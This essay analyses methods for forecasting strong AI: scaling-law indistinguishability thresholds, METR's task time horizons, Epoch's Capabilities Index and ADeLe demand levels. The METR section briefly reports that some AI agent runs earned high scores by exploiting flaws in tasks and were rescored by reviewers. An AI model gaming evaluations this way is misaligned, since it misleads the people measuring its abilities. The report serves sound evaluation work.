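If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, and most games are much shorter, the program presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster, since weak moves would have given it away. Similarly, a model whose text passes for an expert's over the length of a whole scientific paper should be able to do the thinking that such a paper requires. Barnett and Besiroglu call this "indistinguishability implies competence". The scaling law then gives the *N* and *D* that would bring *L* close enough to *E*, and training takes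 about six calculations per parameter per token.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants (*A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7), the term for model size is 0.083 and the term for data is 0.163, so its loss is 0.247 above *E*. An ideal judge therefore needs (ln 10)/0.247, or about nine tokens.

Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding had added to the error. In the new fit, *E* rises from 1.69 to 1.82 and *β* from 0.28 to 0.37. Chinchilla's data term drops to 0.075, its loss is only 0.157 above *E*, and the ideal judge needs about 15 tokens.

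The table extends both calculations to a human judge and a scientific paper, using Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53 and average paper length of 5,600 tokens.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's loss above *E* | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Tokens for an ideal judge to reach 10 to 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Tokens for a human judge | about 500 | about 780 |
| Calculations to train a model that passes for a whole paper | 4 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

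Correcting the constants makes little difference for Chinchilla but lowers the computing power required for a paper about a hundredfold, because the formula has to be extrapolated about five to seven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's 6 × 10²³ calculations. For a model to pass for a whole paper, its loss must also come within 0.022 of *E*, but the standard error of *E* in the corrected fit is 0.03, so even a perfect measurement of the model's loss wouldn't show whether it had reached the threshold.

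If the largest training run in early 2023 used 10²⁵ calculations and effective compute has since grown 10.7-fold a year, AI would cross the corrected threshold in late 2026 and the published one in 2028. Growth is so fast that a hundredfold change in *T* moves the date by only two years, so the date depends more on the other inputs.

### Human judges

The slowdown factor is the weakest of them. Epoch took its median of 53, and a 70% range from about 10 to 290, from a poll of its own staff, and called the factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. A slower judge is easier to fool, so a higher slowdown lowers the threshold. With the corrected constants and everything else the same, a slowdown of 290 would put the threshold at about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which training runs had already passed by 2023. A slowdown of 10 would put it at 4 × 10³², over a hundred million times higher.

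Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that could narrow this range. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure who had written it, and researchers would compare their speed with the ideal judge's. Barnett used a shortcut for his own estimate. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, his plainer account of the method, he suggested judging how long a text Chinchilla can reason through reliably. Anyone who thinks it can manage a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. But the shortcut assumes a link between competence and passing for human, which the method is supposed to establish.

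A constant slowdown may also misdescribe how people judge. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), which is favorable to the method overall, points out that judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it. It suggests that people may sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other, an error that more reading would not necessarily fix.

### Rare mistakes and missing experiments

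The same review mentions models whose output is nearly perfect except for an occasional clear giveaway, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. This is a serious problem because loss measures how well a model predicts human text, while the judge reads the model's own text. Suppose a model matches people exactly, except that one token in a hundred is something no person would write. Its loss is only 0.01 above *E*, so by the formula a human judge with a slowdown of 53 needs about 12,000 tokens to identify it, but anyone who reads its output will notice after about a hundred.

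Mistakes can be much rarer than that and still ruin the work. Suppose expert papers in some field always get one decisive step right, and a model gets it right one time in ten but otherwise writes just as experts do. The extra loss is ln 10 for the whole paper, or 0.0004 per token. That is well below the 0.022 allowed for a model to pass as a paper's author, yet nine in ten of the model's papers would be wrong. A low average loss can't rule this out, so inferring competence from loss also requires an argument that the model's remaining errors fall on unimportant tokens.

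The Chinchilla law describes text from the internet, but the threshold concerns scientific papers. Readers of Barnett's post objected that loss on web text could keep falling while a model got no better at science, and that an important paper differs from everything written before it. Barnett agreed that he had no scaling data for scientific text. On novelty, he replied that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote original poems, and that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches. Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* gives him some support, as it found that a model's loss on one set of text predicts its loss on others fairly regularly. This helps answer the objection about different kinds of text, but not the one about the rare decisive step in an important paper.

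Science also involves work outside of text, such as running experiments. A model could write a convincing report of an experiment that never took place, and a judge with only the report could not tell. Barnett accepted that research takes more than good thinking, and he called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would soon follow from AI that thinks well. The objection is weaker if the target is limited to work done on a computer, but the judge would still need to check whether the finished work was good.

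### An upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu allow that AI could match people without imitating them. A program can play superhuman chess, for example, in a way that no one would mistake for a person's. Their method, the Direct Approach, therefore gives only an upper bound on the computing required. This weakens the method less than it may seem to, because the implication condition can hold even if strong AI arrives before any system reaches the threshold. If all the premises held, the Direct Approach would supply a threshold that meets this condition, which no test score has done.

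An upper bound does not give a date. Barnett's hard limit was 10⁴⁰ calculations using 2022 algorithms, and his central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. To turn its bound into a forecast, Epoch moved every estimate two sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, toward 10²⁵, so 10³² became 10³⁰. It gave no derivation for that fraction. In May 2023 the median date in Epoch's model was 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, and later revisions brought it to 2029.

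The same post reports that the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with inputs from superforecasters in a forecasting tournament. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. Presumably they doubted the method or had never thought through what their inputs implied. Barnett himself thought the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, but expected the existing alternatives to be worse.

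### Training that doesn't imitate people

The Direct Approach assumes that models improve by getting better at predicting human text. Developers now follow this pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests. A model trained this way can become more capable and easier to tell from a person at the same time. The upper bound would still hold, but it would become less and less useful for estimating when strong AI will arrive, because strong AI could arrive with a loss far above the threshold. Similarly, Epoch says that none of the estimates of software progress fully captures the improvements made after pretraining, partly because companies publish too little about how much computing those improvements take.

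Even before reinforcement learning, predicting a model's benchmark scores may not require predicting its loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, compared two ways of predicting a model's scores on common benchmarks from the computing power used to train it. One predicts the loss first and then the score from the loss, while the other predicts the score directly. The direct method extrapolated better, because errors compound across the two steps of the other method. This makes computing power more useful for predicting scores, but a forecaster still has to say which score would mean strong AI.

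## Can the length of tasks that AI completes serve as the measure?

A threshold for strong AI might be easier to argue for if AI were measured in human working time, because most people know roughly what an hour's or a month's work involves, while few have any feeling for 10³⁰ calculations. In 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed such a scale in *Clarifying and Predicting AGI*. In his terms, a *t*-AGI outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert gets time *t* for the task. For example, a one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into shorter parts.

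Ngo's scale nearly meets the implication condition by definition, since a system that beats experts at most cognitive tasks of every length is a strong AI. But the scale has no record to extrapolate, because nobody has tested AI systems from different years on most cognitive tasks, least of all on those that take an expert a year. METR built a record by testing systems on a much narrower set of tasks.

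### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's announcement of the paper (2025), they chose length because AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results, seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step.

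Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has instructions and is scored automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

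An AI agent then gets the same instructions and makes six separate attempts at each task. METR's reviewers look for runs that earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and the left side is the log odds of success. *α* is the log odds on a one-minute task, and *β* is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. The log odds are zero at *p* = 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

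If the fit gives *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. For 80% success, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 26 minutes. For 99%, it is under 40 seconds. An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 would therefore find this system far less impressive than its two-hour horizon suggests. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

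*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, corrects some common misreadings. The horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

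### How fast has the horizon grown?

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Forecasters soon relied on the result. Transformer's critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

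Growth then seemed to speed up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought even faster growth possible, because he had seen reasonable arguments that developers might reach eight-hour tasks by then through much more reinforcement learning.

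METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks in January 2026. The table compares its doubling times with those from the first version.

| Systems released | Version 1.0 (170 tasks) | Version 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns.)

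Testing the same systems on the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The trend line became steeper because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate even more. With version 1.1, the trend since 2019 implies that the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, and the trend since 2024 implies 17-fold.

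*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months on another new set of tasks. That is tenfold growth a year, faster than version 1.1's trend since 2023 but slower than its trend since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, had already estimated tenfold growth but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of developers' spending on computing. The November figure gives no sign of a slowdown, though a trend line fitted to several years of data would show one only after a delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to faster progress inside that company.

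The horizon has grown exponentially for seven years, which few measures of AI can match, but its growth rate has roughly doubled in that time. A forecaster in early 2025 who projected the seven-month doubling time forward with a narrow error range would have been badly wrong within two years.

### Too few long tasks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end, but she predicted 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

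In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had forecast for the end of the year. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 32 hours by December. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

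METR could hardly measure the length of tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. The data included only 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so METR had only five unsolved tasks with which to find the limit of its ability. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

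Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that it thought would take eight hours or more. Thirty month-long tasks, each attempted by four people, would take ten years of paid work. If the tasks took a year each, METR would also have to wait a year for the results, and at the current rate the horizon would grow tenfold in that time. The November tasks include much longer ones, but METR estimated how long people would take on them rather than timing them.

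This puts more weight on the human times, which METR treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people's times typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

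A factor of 2.3 matters little for a forecast, because it is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate. But ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who work faster, then the long tasks look shorter than they are, the measured horizons of the best systems are too low, and the true growth rate is higher than the measured one.

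### Is an hour a unit of ability?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a single flexible curve from task length to difficulty for all the systems. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did. It is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

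This does limited damage to the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability on a scale without units, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight line had smoothed over the flat stretch. The published figures therefore seem to track ability at software tasks well, though the conversion of ability into minutes is doubtful. That conversion matters little for estimating *g*, but a forecaster who sets *T* at a month of work relies on it far beyond the range of the data. The longest tasks in version 1.1 take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight above that. If year-long tasks were hardly any harder for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could rise from a week to a year with very little improvement in the systems.

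Adam Scholl, a critic of forecasts based on the horizon, raises the more basic objection that task length isn't a natural unit of ability. A task can be hard for an AI for many reasons, such as unclear goals, missing information or the need for a new idea, and the time a person takes reflects these only roughly. Nguyen and Fithian cite some evidence for this from outside software. In METR's own study of questions about videos, the time people took was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded, and a study by Mertens and others found something similar for a wide range of economically useful tasks.

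The usual reply is that the regularity is empirical and was found without assuming that task length is a natural unit. METR calculates the horizons without using the systems' release dates, so its method can't have created the exponential growth. On METR's software tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts AI success well. Moore's law was useful for decades even though nobody had shown that the number of transistors on a chip is a natural unit of computing.

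This is a good reply for projecting the horizon a year or two ahead on similar tasks, but it doesn't help with *T*. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal units, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat. A small gain on a benchmark can be a large one in ability, or the reverse. If so, a regular trend from 4 minutes to 12 hours gives little indication of how much ability another tenfold increase would add.

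### A month, a career or no limit

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. If the original rate continued, they expected AI to reach this horizon within five years and automate many software tasks that take people a month. They chose a month partly because new employees need about that long to learn their way around a company and become useful. Ngo's argument suggests using a year instead. A stricter forecaster might require a whole career, since people keep building on what they learned decades earlier.

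The formula from the first section turns each threshold into a date, starting from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026.

| Threshold | Working hours | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 3.8 | spring 2028 | spring 2027 |
| One year | 2,000 | 7.4 | mid-2030 | spring 2028 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 12.7 | mid-2033 | late 2029 |

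A career is almost 500 times as long as a month, but at the faster rate the horizon would grow from a month to a career in less than three years. So if the horizon keeps growing this fast, disagreement about the right number of hours matters less than it seems. The dates are still of little use for predicting strong AI unless reaching one of these horizons on METR's tasks would imply it.

Cotra makes the best case for a fairly low threshold on task length. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of programming is easier to divide, and people almost always split projects that take years into smaller pieces. Perhaps few year-long projects are really single tasks. If so, once agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, AI managers could divide a project of any size among AI workers, using written records instead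 of relying on one person to remember the whole project.

She thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding its overall purpose, and working out how to split a six-month project into clean pieces might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep, so it might work for a surprising number of software projects. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need, which would avoid counting work that a team can share out. METR already excludes the clearest cases; for example, it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

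If Cotra's argument worked completely, no finite horizon would mark the arrival of strong AI. A system that could continue any project indefinitely would do as well on long tasks as on short ones, so in METR's formula *β* would be zero and *α*/*β* would have no finite value. An exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon, so a forecaster would need a faster-growing curve that does, or would have to track *β* instead. So far there is little sign of *β* falling. When Nguyen and Fithian compared versions of METR's formula, the one with the same *β* for every system predicted results better than the one that gave each system its own. Strong AI also doesn't require an infinite horizon, since human experts sometimes fail at METR's tasks too.

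METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The professionals who set the human times had never seen the project before, so the horizon describes what a new hire could do in eight hours. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is ten doublings behind, or three years at the November rate. Forecasts can allow for that lag if every field keeps the same pace, but METR's evidence comes from fields in which somebody can score the answers, and many jobs depend on work that is harder to score.

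### When nobody can score the work automatically

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, and METR's original tasks can be checked this way. But code can pass every test and still be unfit for use, and in METR's follow-up research, AI agents succeeded substantially less often when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

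The November update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the staff's judgment unless an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. If so, there is no trend to extrapolate for the part of the work that matters most for the implication condition.

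OpenAI has published figures on real work. In November 2026 it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks that employees had delegated to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
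| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model).

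These figures look poor beside a claim OpenAI made two months earlier. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that could carry out tasks taking a skilled researcher a few days. The figures and the claim don't quite conflict, because the intern's tasks are well defined and a person directs the work. But whether an AI "can do a task of this length" depends heavily on who defines the task and how much help is allowed.

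### The gap between benchmarks and work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures to argue that METR's graph misleads people. He compared horizons based on benchmarks with horizons based on work inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

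The claim about the growth rate matters more. If benchmarks exaggerated the horizon by a constant factor of 33, forecasters could correct for it by adding five doublings, or a year and a half at the November rate. But if the exaggeration keeps growing, no fixed correction will work, and a threshold on METR's tasks won't correspond to any particular level of ability at work.

OpenAI's table allows a rough check. If each band is represented by its midpoint, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates rest on only two bands, and the 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks in the table. But they are close to Naam's 12 minutes, and the difference in growth between the two horizons suggests that his conclusion about growth depends heavily on the choice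 of 80%.

One of the three objections Naam's article answers is that he used the wrong measure of benchmark performance. He did not have METR horizons for these models and estimated them from their scores on Epoch AI's combined scale of ability, so his factors of 33 and 41 are uncertain. Some gap would remain even without these estimates, since METR gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, while OpenAI's newer agents managed roughly 2 hours at work in October.

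Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. He complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check this. The similar figures from OpenAI and Google are weak evidence against it, since Anthropic would have to be an exception.

The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, could explain more. Researchers try ideas that turn out not to work, and they sometimes leave out information that an agent needs. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To complete 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. For the hypothetical system with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, this lowers the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to 5, while the 50% horizon falls only from 128 minutes to 85. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a strong AI would have no 80% horizon.

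Impossible tasks would also keep the 80% horizon low while the 50% horizon grew, which is the pattern in OpenAI's figures. But agents that still make careless mistakes on short tasks would produce the same pattern. In that case, Naam would be right that they are much further from replacing researchers than the benchmarks suggest. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to give skilled people a sample of the tasks the agents failed and see how many they finish.

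## Can many tests be combined into one scale?

METR's time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, and few of them are still hard for the best models. Epoch AI tries to avoid both limits by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to take all of them, and the scale has no top score, so scores can keep rising after any one benchmark saturates.

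### How the index links tests

The idea comes from item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the students together, using only the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

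score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log odds of the score are *α*(*C* − *D*).

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still differ in slope. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with ability near 145 very well, but saturates soon above that level.

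Models that take both an old test and a new one link the two. Suppose that an old test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, and that four models get these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not taken | 125 |
| Q | 73% | 5% | 135 |
| R | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| S | not taken | 73% | 155 |

The old test gives the abilities of P, Q and R. On the new test, the log odds rise from −3 for Q to −2 for R. That is 1 unit over 5 points of ability, so the new test's slope is also 0.2. R's log odds are 2 units below the 50% mark, or 10 points of ability, so the new test's difficulty is 150. S's log odds are 1 unit above that mark, or 5 points, so S has an ability of 155.

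So S is 30 points ahead of P, although they have no test in common. On the old test, S would have scored over 99%, and so would a much better model with an ability of 170. The new test still separates those two, at 73% and 98%. When the new test saturates too, a third can replace it, provided that some models take both tests.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They also had to choose the units, because more than one choice fits the scores equally well. In the example, setting the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 would change the four abilities to −1, 1, 2 and 5 without changing the fit. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a reading test, to 0, which gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI has since rescaled the abilities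 so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

### How regular is the trend?

The method doesn't use release dates, but the ability of the best models still rises in a fairly straight line over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that it grows by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, judging by the two models used to set that scale.

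A line with one bend fits better. The paper placed the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI later gave the two rates as about 8 and 15 points a year, and warned that its figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. The bend roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024.

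The trend has held up well since the paper came out in late 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150 points by definition. Growth of 0.55 or 0.689 units a year would give a score between 164 and 168 points 13 months later. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and Lee reported that it scored 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Fable 5.1 also had 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Such small shifts are normal because Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds data.

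The acceleration is less certain. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data, it found an acceleration in 38% of the cases that had none. Other measures partly support the acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, though by 40% instead of 90% and six months later. Progress on a combined index of mathematics tests sped up too, but progress on WeirdML did not.

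The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, argued in November 2026 that the bend in the industry-wide line came from one company. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead, while Anthropic's kept improving at their old rate until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor. If so, the best score can change pace whenever a different company takes the lead, and a forecaster who has only the industry-wide line can't predict the change.

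Perfect scores cause a more technical problem, because under the formula only a model of infinite ability would score 100%. In November 2026, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method that counts any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method has better-justified error ranges. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on the 99.9% limit. On a test with a slope of 0.2, raising the limit to 99.99% adds 11.5 points to the ability that a perfect score implies, which is most of a year's progress. Scores on other tests would bring the estimate back down, but only if those tests are still hard enough.

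### What would 200 points mean?

The index has a good record on the predictability condition compared with the other measures of AI. It does less well on the implication condition. If the best models have 166 points and gain 14 a year, they will reach 180 in a year and 250 in six years, but nobody knows whether either score would mean strong AI. Epoch AI itself calls absolute values of the index "meaningless by themselves".

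Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret the numbers. One is to compare them with the gaps between familiar models. GPT-5 scores about 25 points higher than GPT-4, so a forecaster can ask what a model could do after two more gains of that size. Few people have a clear answer, and their impressions don't always match the index. In the paper's figures, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is perhaps double the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier gain more impressive. The paper suggests that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later gain feel smaller, or that data on the early models were too sparse.

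The other way is to convert the index into time horizons. The two match closely. A straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon explains 85% of the variation, and when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But this still requires a threshold for strong AI, in hours instead of points. The conversion also adds its own error, as in Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work.

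Human scores don't provide a threshold either. The average person gets 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and would almost certainly get 0% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the formula gives the same person very different abilities depending on the test. The formula works better for AI models because their strengths are more alike. But Claude models still do better than the index predicts on a test of fixing software and worse on one involving pictures.

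A high combined score can hide a serious weakness, as it can with the battery of human abilities. If two models each scored 200 points, perhaps only one would be strong AI. The score also depends on how Epoch AI divides up the tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

Epoch AI has compared the index with its own work. In October 2026 it tested six models, including the two then at the top of the index, on 11 realistic tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong (2026) describes the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard for an employee, and Epoch AI concluded that they could not yet automate its staff's jobs. If that standard is fair, no index value reached so far is high enough for strong AI. That puts a lower limit on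 *T*, but the limit will rise with the index until a model passes.

### Levels with a description

ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, is a set of scales on which each level has a written description. Lexin Zhou and colleagues chose 18 dimensions, mostly mental skills and fields of knowledge, and described what a task at each level from 0 to 5 demands. They then had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and compared its ratings with people's on a sample. For reasoning about space and physical objects, their examples include:

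| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copying text without regard to its layout |
| 3 | Picturing where a ball thrown in a light wind will land |
| 5 | Writing instructions for assembling a complex machine |

For most fields of knowledge, the levels follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. Each level of the Volume dimension stands for about ten times as much working time as the one before, and level 5 starts at 16 hours.

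A model at level 4 on one dimension should correctly answer about half of the questions that demand level 4 on that dimension and level 4 or lower on every other. Its level therefore indicates something about what it can do, and doesn't change when someone tests another model. Separate levels also show a weakness on one dimension, which the ECI would average away.

This makes a threshold easier to state, but the obvious one, level 5 on every dimension, has already failed as a sign of strong AI. The best of the 21 language models with ADeLe profiles have passed it, after rising in roughly straight lines on most dimensions. Taken literally, their scores mean they can handle graduate-level questions of every kind in the set. But all the questions are in text, the models had no tools, and no dimension covers acting over a long period. No question demands more than level 5, so any higher level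 for a model is extrapolated from how rarely it fails on easier questions.

Someone could write harder levels. On the Volume scale, level 6 would start at about 160 hours, roughly the working month that METR considered as a threshold. Scoring would remain difficult, because many tasks require several abilities at once. Suppose a question needs level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science. A model with level 6 in mathematics and level 1 in natural science will probably fail it, and ADeLe's method then counts the failure against the model's mathematical ability.

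The descriptions also don't make the steps equal. Going from elementary to middle school knowledge may be a much smaller step for an AI than going from undergraduate to graduate knowledge, or a larger one.

### The case against every vertical axis

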